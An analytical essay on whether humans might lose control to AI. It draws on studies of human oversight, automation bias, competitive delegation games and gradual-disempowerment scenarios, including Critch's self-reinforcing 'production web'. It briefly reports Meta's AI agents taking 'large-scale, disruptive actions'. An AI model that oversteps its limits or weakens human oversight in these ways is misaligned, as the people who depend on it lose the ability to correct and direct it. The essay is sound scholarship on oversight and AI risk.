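A state senator said in a Utah Department of Commerce press release that the partnership with Doctronic ensured that automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". That fairly describes the phase in which doctors approve every renewal, but not the planned final phase, in which most renewals would go out without any doctor looking at them.

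Institutions have two reasons to keep moving down the list. Each stage produces a record of the AI's performance, and a good record is a reason to supervise less. Supervision also uses up the labour that delegation was supposed to save. A doctor who checks one prescription in twenty instead of all of them does 95% less checking. These reasons would also apply to a central bank or an army, but the record would build up much more slowly. A doctor can judge hundreds of acne prescriptions in a few weeks, while a country might fight one war in a generation.

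### Where AI already decides

By late 2026 AI was making many small decisions and informing some large ones. The US Navy's Phalanx gun makes decisions within narrow limits that people have set. For larger decisions, military AI mostly informs commanders. NATO, for example, announced in 2025 that it had bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir to help its staff combine intelligence, plan operations and select targets.

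In finance, programs carry out trades without a person approving each one, although people choose the strategy and how much money to risk. Newer AI systems may be choosing more of the strategy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays company founders' accounts of profits from AI trading in shares and on Kalshi, a prediction market. These accounts are weak evidence, since founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

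Governments have been more cautious about using AI in their own decisions than about letting private companies use it in theirs. The day after the start of Nolla's pilot, in which Utah let a company's AI prescribe drugs, the state's governor signed an order on the use of AI in state agencies. Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* (2026) describes the order as setting standards for "human-guided" AI.

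Companies have tried to go further, with mixed results. Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise itself around AI agents and cut some teams by 60%, according to an Ars Technica report summarised by AI Forecast Ledger. The agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions". In radiology, AI has changed the job but people still do it, despite a prominent AI scientist's prediction that computers would replace doctors.

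This evidence suggests that people delegate small decisions once AI is good enough and take them back when it works badly. It does not show AI making large-scale decisions in the sense that step 2 requires. The argument that AI would gain lasting control of large decisions must therefore include a reason why people would delegate even if they would rather not.

### Competitive pressure

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that competition could push states and companies to cede control to AI, and to deploy it in unsafe ways that are in nobody's interest.

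A simple game shows how this can happen. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to let AI run their military planning. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are made up.

| | B does not delegate | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not delegate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B does not delegate, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by refusing. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two states end up worse off because their advantages cancel out and both have given up control of their forces.

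This result depends on the numbers, and several things could change it, including enforcement. If an outside body imposed a fine worth more than 1 on any state that delegated, both would refuse to delegate. But inspectors would have to detect delegation, which is hard because a general who signs whatever the AI proposes looks much like one who treats its proposals as advice.

Repeated play can also help. Suppose the two states face the same choice repeatedly, with probability w of another round after each one. Each refuses to delegate until the other delegates, then delegates in every later round. If both keep refusing, each has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − w). A state that delegates first gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, for an expected total of 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Refusing is at least as good if w is 1/2 or more. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time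 can therefore hold back, if each can see what the other is doing. They can't rely on this if a state that delegates first could win outright, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

Finally, delegation may work badly. If the AI's mistakes take 2 points from whoever delegates, A gets only 2 by delegating when B refuses, and 0 when B delegates too. A then does better by refusing, whatever B does. Meta's abandoned plan suggests that some companies are in this position today. But this is a weak reason to expect people to refuse permanently, because the mistakes should do less damage as AI improves.

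The game also assumes that neither side wants both to delegate. If they don't mind that outcome, they face no dilemma and will delegate without any pressure. Competition matters most to step 2 when people have good reasons not to delegate.

### If most people refuse

Delegation could spread even if most states and companies resisted the pressure, because those that delegated might grow faster until they controlled most of the world's resources.

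Let p be the share of resources that delegators start with, g their yearly growth rate and r the growth rate of everyone else. Delegators reach half of all resources after

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

years. If they start with 10% and grow by 5% a year while the others grow by 3%, this takes about 114 years. If they grow by 10% a year, it takes about 33. A smaller start delays the result less than one might expect:

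| Delegators' starting share | Years to reach half, growing 5% against 3% | Years to reach half, growing 10% against 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 33 |
| 1% | 239 | 70 |

The calculation assumes that growth rates stay constant, delegation causes the difference between them, and nobody changes sides. The change would come sooner if refusers saw the gap and began to delegate. It would come later, or never, if delegators lost their advantage, which could happen if refusers taxed them, stopped trading with them, or grew faster by buying their cheap goods and copying their inventions.

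The refusers would not have to become poor either. If their wealth grew 3% a year, they would be about 29 times richer after 114 years. They would have lost only their share of the total, and some of them might accept that to keep making their own decisions.

History gives some support to the idea that growth matters more than preference. In the Hear This Idea interview *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel gives two examples. Farming societies could generally expand onto land that hunter-gatherers had controlled, and states that hesitated to industrialise became easier to colonise. He doubts that people could have prevented such changes even if they had foreseen them, because they could not realistically have coordinated. Both examples involve conquest or outside pressure, so they are weaker evidence about groups living under a common law than about groups that fall behind rivals willing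 to use force.

How much control a larger share of resources would bring depends on whether the competition is within a democracy or between states. In a democracy, a company with half of the country's wealth gets no extra votes, and a majority that refuses to delegate decisions to AI can pass laws that bind the company, though the company may still be able to buy influence over those laws. There is no such majority between states, and a state that falls far enough behind may have to accept terms set by its rival's AI.

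## Does a person who approves AI decisions still determine them?

Suppose a government lets an AI system prepare every budget, law and military plan, but a minister has to sign each one before it takes effect. If signing gives the minister effective control, human judgement still determines what happens, and step 3 of the argument is false. If signing is a formality, the minister has only nominal control.

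### A test of control

A person has effective control over an AI's decision if their judgement can change the outcome and they can tell when it should. A reviewer who rejected proposals by tossing a coin would change many outcomes without controlling them, because the coin toss has nothing to do with whether a proposal is good. An analyst who spots every mistake but cannot stop any of them has no control either.

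*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an overseer needs. Two match this test: causal power (the ability to make a relevant change) and epistemic access (knowing what to do and when). The overseer must also be able to carry out the action and want to prevent the harm. A clerk who has to justify every veto to an impatient manager may notice a mistake and still let it through.

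A good way to measure a person's control over an AI's decisions is to slip known mistakes in among its proposals and count how many the person stops. How often the person disagrees with the AI is not a reliable measure, because a reviewer who approves 1,000 sound proposals may have been ready to stop the first bad one, while another may reject dozens for no good reason.

### When a veto adds mistakes

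Time is one limit on review. A reviewer who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, without a break. If forming an independent view of a case takes ten minutes, the reviewer can do so for only 48 of them. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the 400 recommendations include eight mistakes, and a random 48 would contain about one of those. The reviewer could instead glance at all 400, but would then mostly be checking whether each recommendation looks reasonable, and many wrong ones would pass that check.

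More time helps only if the reviewer is good enough at telling the AI's correct decisions from its errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If a reviewer catches half of those errors but also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct decisions, 10 errors remain and 49 are added, so the total rises from 20 to 59.

More generally, let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

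(1 − *c*)*e* + *f*(1 − *e*),

so review reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). For the reviewer in the example, the AI would have to be wrong in more than one case in 11. The same person would have improved a worse system, cutting 200 errors in 1,000 cases to 140. Reviewers who are useful today can therefore become harmful as the AI gets better, without getting any worse at their job.

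In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors, who had the final say, made more errors than if they had accepted every AI answer.

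| | Invented example | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 736 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 92 |
| AI errors that the person put right | 10 | 31 |
| Correct AI answers that the person rejected | 49 | 67 |
| Errors after the person's decision | 59 | 128 |

At these rates, the doctors would have improved on the AI only if it had been wrong more than about 24% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because they answered written questions and couldn't examine a patient.

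A hospital or bank that keeps such statistics has a good reason to narrow the veto, for example by demanding written reasons, asking for a second signature or allowing vetoes only in certain kinds of case. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania already requires written justification and a supervisor's approval when child welfare staff override its screening algorithm. Such rules may well improve decisions, but they also reduce the number of outcomes that a reviewer's judgement can change. An institution that keeps tightening them moves towards the later stages of delegation, where people check only a sample.

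### When a veto is worth having

The result reverses if the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. A nurse who has seen the patient may notice that the recorded weight is wrong. If such knowledge cut wrongful vetoes in the example from 5% to 0.5%, errors would fall from 20 to about 15.

Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the institution can pick out 50 cases that contain 10 of the 20 errors, perhaps because those cases are unusual. With the same skill as before, the reviewer catches five of those errors and wrongly overturns two correct decisions, so the total falls from 20 errors to 17.

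Finally, some errors matter much more than others. The reviewer in the example prevents 10 mistakes but makes 49 wrongful vetoes, which is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful veto. Mistakenly launching a nuclear weapon could easily be that much worse than mistakenly delaying a launch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar on human oversight, therefore recommends that overseers reduce the severity of harms as well as their number, and it includes the risks that human intervention adds.

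Many large-scale decisions are of this kind. They are also rare, so an institution would find it very hard to measure whether its leaders' vetoes do more harm than good. The statistical case for narrowing the veto is therefore weaker for these decisions, which matter most to step 3, than for routine ones. But leaders who make such a decision once in a career get little practice at spotting bad advice.

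### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

People tend to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them enough, which psychologists call automation bias. This can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that came close to the ideal test, because the researchers planted the mistakes themselves. In summer 2025 they asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. Half could consult genuine ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. The doctors were free to ignore the advice,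 but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

Automation bias may explain only part of this gap. In three cases, the group with flawed advice was misled and also went without good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller problem among specialists who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a clinical threshold only 67 times, but 38 of those switches were for the worse and 29 for the better. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for a reviewer with 72 seconds per case.

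Evidence that accompanies an AI's advice can help people accept correct advice, but it can also lead them to accept wrong advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had answered wrongly adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought one of its sources supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. But when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the share of doctors who kept their answer fell from 23 of 25 to 8 of 23 if a source seemed to support the AI. These numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The doctors checked the evidence and misjudged it rather than deferring blindly, so more checking of the same kind might not have prevented their mistakes.

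### Do people and AI decide better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, a person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped on tasks where people were better than the AI, and hurt where the AI was better.

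Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. However, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, a slightly larger gap than in the earlier analysis.

The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The results also varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did most of the searching and reading, with only small human checks. Still, medical trials have had similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 gave doctors no significant improvement, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026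 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors and AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

People may still add something. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this pattern may have other causes. Dividing the work also fits the counterfactual test, since a person may have real control over the part they handle. But under step 1 of the argument, AI can do everything people do. Once AI is better at each part, an institution that cares only about results has less reason to reserve a part for a person.

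### Can reviewers keep their skills?

Reviewers need skill to recognise a mistake, and may lose it if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

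The study did not randomly assign doctors to exposure to AI, so something else may explain the result. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors may also have been busier, since the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025).

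A later trial found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The other seven went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss among the experienced doctors. It suggests that any loss was smaller than in Poland, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

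There is more reason to worry about people who are still learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let people ask AI for help with logic puzzles and then took the AI away. Those who had asked for help did worse without it, and their earlier scores had overstated what they could do alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved mathematical problems. Here too, once the AI was removed, those who had used it solved fewer problems than a control group.

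These experiments were short, and schools and employers could have people practise unaided. But practice takes time, and an institution may be reluctant to set that time aside if the AI rarely fails. Experienced doctors who review AI's work today learned to do that work without AI, but their successors may have to judge work they have never done.

### When the judgement itself comes from AI

The counterfactual test assumes that people apply their own judgement. If a minister asks an AI system for a plan, asks the same system whether to approve it, and follows its advice, a different decision by the minister would still have changed the outcome, even though the minister's decision came from the AI.

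In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

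Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent the text almost unchanged and came back for the next instruction. They could veto any message by not sending it, yet some later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message may not come back to tell the AI.

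Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than other conversations. In a separate sample of rated conversations, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed.

The study is weak evidence about governments because it covers one company's consumer service, looks at each conversation in isolation and mostly measures the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also don't count all deference as a loss of control. Their example is someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they want with GPS. People lose control when they stop working out for themselves where they want to go.

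### Oversight that reassures without controlling

Green argues that weak human oversight can be worse than none. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including legal duties to keep a person involved, and found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms, because officials and the public believe that someone is supervising them.

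One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score, which it treated as evidence that the judge was in control. Green points out that this reasoning undermines the case for using the scores at all, because they can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

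Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who approve a system's decisions. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false match by facial recognition software, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the officers. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility, because they had chosen to introduce a system with known flaws. The officers had nominal control over the arrest but no say in whether to introduce the software.

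There is some evidence that people in such positions also feel less responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had contributed less to the crash.

Much of Green's evidence concerns crude risk scores and unreliable facial recognition, and better AI would answer some of his complaints. It would not answer his complaint about reassurance, because a person's signature can look like control however good the system is. Green accepts that better design could help, for instance by having people decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's advice. But the doctors in the skin study did this and still made more errors than the AI.

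He proposes moving oversight from the single decision to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. People would then control which systems make decisions and for what purpose, even if they could not improve on each decision.

### How people direct experts

This is also the best reply to step 3. People have always directed experts whose work they could not do or even check. Councillors who want a bridge for their town may know no structural engineering, but they decide where it should go and how much it may cost. They pay an independent inspector, ask a second firm whether the design makes sense, and dismiss the first firm if it performs badly. Requiring the councillors to approve every bolt would probably make the bridge worse.

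The council passes the counterfactual test for the choice it cares about. If the councillors had wanted a tunnel, the town would have one, and they can tell which of the two they want without being engineers. Similarly, a patient directs a surgeon and a government directs its generals. Sharma and colleagues make a related point about doctors, who control both a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows. Whether this disempowers the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest, and medical training and ethics exist partly to ensure that.

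The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* rejects any such comparison. It defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, and concludes that building something more intelligent than people is the same as giving up control. Under that definition step 3 needs no evidence, but the definition assumes that people and the AI are opponents. The engineers are far better than the councillors at building bridges, yet the councillors remain in charge because the engineers are trying to build what the councillors asked for. An aligned AI, meaning one that pursues its users' goals, could likewise leave its users in charge.

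People could lose control of nearly all individual decisions and still determine the direction of a society, as long as the council's methods keep working. So step 3 does not follow just because people are poor at reviewing those decisions.

### When the auditors and advisers are AI too

Those methods partly rely on other human experts. The council can trust the inspector because the inspector understands bridges and does not work for the builder. If AI is also better than people at inspecting and advising, it will probably do those jobs too.

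Setting goals is the part of a decision that people could most easily keep control of, because they don't need technical skill to know what they value. But they choose between options that others describe to them. If AI estimates the costs of a bridge and a tunnel, and nobody can check the figures, the estimates may determine which one gets built. Broad goals also leave many choices open. If a government asks for prosperity and security without saying how much of one to give up for the other, an AI system that makes that tradeoff thousands of times is making policy. To stay in control, people would have to keep checking the results of their instructions and revising them.

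People can still audit AI decisions when they can see the results for themselves or when checking is much easier than doing the work. Anyone can see that a bridge has collapsed, but the effects of a law on the next generation are much harder to see. If only AI can measure those effects, people have to take an AI auditor's report on trust, like any other expert opinion. Having a second AI audit the first doesn't solve this unless a person can check something at the end of the chain.

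Rival advisers remain useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems are each wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in fewer than one of those cases on average. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong in 10, and their agreement will reassure people when it shouldn't. Vaccaro and colleagues used a second AI from a different family to check the first in their own analysis, but cautioned that models from different families may still make similar errors. When advisers disagree, people know which cases to review, but someone must still decide which adviser is right. A council can ask both to explain themselves in plain language, though the study of doctors suggests that people may find a wrong answer convincing if the evidence presented with it looks good.

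People can still dismiss a particular AI system if they have others to choose from, and the company that sells the system therefore has a reason to keep them satisfied. This gives them control only if they can tell that the current system is doing badly and the replacement would act differently. Dismissing AI altogether is much harder. The council could do it only if some engineers still knew how to build a bridge without AI and the town could accept one that took longer to build, cost more and was perhaps less safe.

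## What happens to human influence when institutions no longer need people?

A town council that cannot build a bridge without AI still has reasons to serve its residents. They elect it, pay taxes to it and do much of the work it depends on. If AI did that work, and most taxes came from AI-run companies, the council would still face elections but would lose most of its other reasons to care what people want. Companies, broadcasters and national governments could lose their reasons in the same way. Step 3 of the argument might then be true of a whole society, even if people kept all their current formal rights.

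### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on human work and thought.
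3. As AI replaces human work and thought, this dependence shrinks and people's deliberate choices lose force too.
4. Institutions already have some incentives to harm people, and AI would follow those incentives more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

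The argument depends most on the claim that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them to a rival. A government that starves its citizens soon has nobody to tax or send to war, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Culture is limited too, because a way of life that stopped people from working or raising children would die out. These limits have allowed a great deal of cruelty. But nobody has seen how a state behaves without them, because even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to produce and fight, as Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

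Losses of human influence could reinforce each other. A company that replaces its workers with AI may spend some of its profits lobbying for laws that make replacement easier and persuading the public that replacement is progress. The state comes to rely on taxes from such companies and has less reason to listen to citizens. Citizens who have less say find it harder to protect their incomes, and if AI also produces most of what they read and watch, they may find it harder to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

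In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't. A police force might reduce reported crimes without preventing more crime, and investors might grow richer on paper while losing effective control over what they own. People would find such mistakes harder to correct as AI became better at reasoning than they were, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

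Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, put more weight on how companies interact. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagined competition pushing one company after another to automate its management, while the companies trade more and more with each other. This "production web" becomes too fast and complicated for people to regulate. It eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues extend the story to culture and the state, which people would otherwise use to stop a production web.

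### Human work in an automated economy

Suppose AI work can fully replace human work, so that both can be measured in the same units. If people do 100 units of work and AI does 10, people do 91% of the total. If people still do 100 units but AI does 10,000, their share falls to 1%. Their bargaining power falls too. If output is proportional to work, a general strike would cut output by 91% in the first economy and by 1% in the second.

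In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to wages in such an economy. His model's two main premises are that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo assumes only that automating everything would be possible, not that it would be worthwhile.

He calls work "bottleneck" work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His possible examples include producing energy, advancing science, keeping a country secure and making decisions. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality or judging, is "supplementary". People may value it, but the economy could keep growing without more of it. In the model, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, because the limited number of people would otherwise hold back growth. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but only if it isn't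 worth the computing power needed to automate it.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the economy's computing power, C is the computing power needed to replicate what all human workers do, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Labour's share of income is C/(Q + C). For a given population C is limited, so the share approaches zero as Q grows.

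Wages don't approach zero, because a person whose work would take 1,000 units of computing power to replicate earns whatever 1,000 units can produce, however large the economy becomes. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to automate, since employers would otherwise automate it. Restrepo concludes that average wages would still be higher than before such AI existed. People could therefore be richer than today while contributing almost nothing that the economy needs.

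Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Today's computers would then match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so people still supply nearly all of the combined computing power. If computers reached the upper limit, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

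In *Discussion*, a commentary on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of its assumptions. Some work may be valuable because a person does it; hardly anyone would want machines to replace athletes, for example. Restrepo grants that people may prefer a human therapist or doctor, but asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues also show that the economy could keep growing without automating every task, so a few protected professions would not necessarily preserve labour's importance.

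Their point about spending is a better reason to doubt that labour's share would fall to zero. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment, whereas Restrepo's model assumes that the pattern stays the same. If people wanted human teachers and carers and kept spending a constant share of their income on them, labour would keep a share of the economy. But workers' income would then depend on customers' preferences, and many of those customers would be owners of capital.

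Thompson and colleagues are also less confident that workers would gain. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Owners of AI might also use their wealth to gain political power and change how income is distributed, and workers might then be paid less than their work is worth. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as one of its feedback loops, but Restrepo's model leaves it out by assuming competitive markets.

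Finally, computing power may not keep growing as the model assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can make up for slow progress in chips. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have. But algorithms have limits too, and automation can remain uneconomic long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues (2024) that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Labour's share could therefore stay high for decades, which would delay the loss of influence but not prevent it.

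### Could people live from capital?

People can have economic power without working. Matthew Barnett argues that people could keep their property and live off their capital after AI replaced their labour. Many retired people already do this, and companies still compete for their money and politicians for their votes.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more copies, and competition may push the systems' pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI's income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

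One reply is that the argument about wages would also prove that companies can never grow, since competition limits their profits too. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might do the same. This is a good reply if AI can own property, or if people stop checking what AI does with their property. It has less force if AI only manages people's money, because the profits still belong to those people.

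Kulveit's own reply was that property is worth something only if a government protects it, and that people without wages would depend more heavily on that protection. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but people who lose their savings today can still go to work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on. Kulveit also doubts that ordinary investors could keep up with an economy where technology changed so radically. At the time of the exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But such rules would also exclude most AI systems, so they mainly favour well-connected investors.

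Investors may lose influence even as their wealth grows. Suppose an owner earns a 10% return each year and spends half of that return, while the economy grows by 10%. In 15 years, the owner's wealth roughly doubles, but their share of the economy halves. The lost share goes to whoever reinvests more. Humans keep that influence, though it becomes more concentrated, if the share goes to other people, but they may lose it if the share goes to companies whose owners have stopped supervising the AI that runs them.

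Income from capital therefore protects owners, and mostly protects their standard of living. Davidson accepts that his argument points towards "significant concentration of economic power among humans". He suggests that the state could protect everyone by giving each citizen capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income that didn't depend on the government renewing it every year. But this would require a law, preferably passed while most people still had enough political influence to demand it.

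### Who would shape culture?

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of what people read, watch and listen to, and to replace some human company. Davidson objects that people would still choose what to consume. Anyone whom AI exploited, for example through addictive videos, would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. This argument, unlike the one about capital, implies some protection for everyone, since people don't have to be rich to choose what they watch.

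Kulveit replied that consumers' preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture shapes what people choose. His example was anonymous social media accounts in India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but influence political debate in the United States and even the opinions of one of the world's richest people. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But many people already produce clickbait for money, and human ownership does not protect the audience.

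One commenter on Davidson's post suggested that even a large imbalance in media production might not matter, because people have limited time and attention. If pro-human groups ran 1% of the AI systems that produce media and groups favouring AI ran the other 99%, both might still be able to make material about as engaging as it could get. People could then choose the message they preferred, but only if platforms showed them both.

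### States that don't need their citizens' taxes

Some states already get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources instead of from taxing their people. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their history is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross analysed 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar association, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for the idea that oil money allows governments to tax less, buy off opponents and pay for stronger security forces.

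Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Countries with a lot of oil may be authoritarian for other reasons, such as their earlier history, so Haber and Menaldo followed the same countries over long periods. They found that these countries did not become more authoritarian as their reliance on resources grew. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, by which time many governments had taken control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil matters politically when the government itself receives the money.

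Existing institutions also seem to matter. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and has remained one. Wealthy oil monarchies such as Kuwait have limited their citizens' political power but provided them with generous services and public jobs. A state that doesn't need people's taxes can evidently still treat them well.

The comparison probably understates the danger from AI, because oil states still need people to run the ministries, guard the ruler and staff the hospitals, even if many of those workers come from abroad. A state with AI that could do everything would not need them. But a democracy that automates its economy would start with courts, parties and a free press, which many oil states lacked when the money arrived. The evidence makes it plausible that governments would become less responsive, but it doesn't show that every government would.

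### Would the people in charge stay in charge?

People could lose influence over their rulers without those rulers losing influence to AI. If a president and a few company owners still directed everything, most people would be powerless, but human judgement would still determine the future, so step 3 would be false.

Davidson thinks that if AI is aligned with the people who direct it, a few leaders are more likely to keep control than everyone is to lose it. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would have strong selfish reasons not to give up control. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

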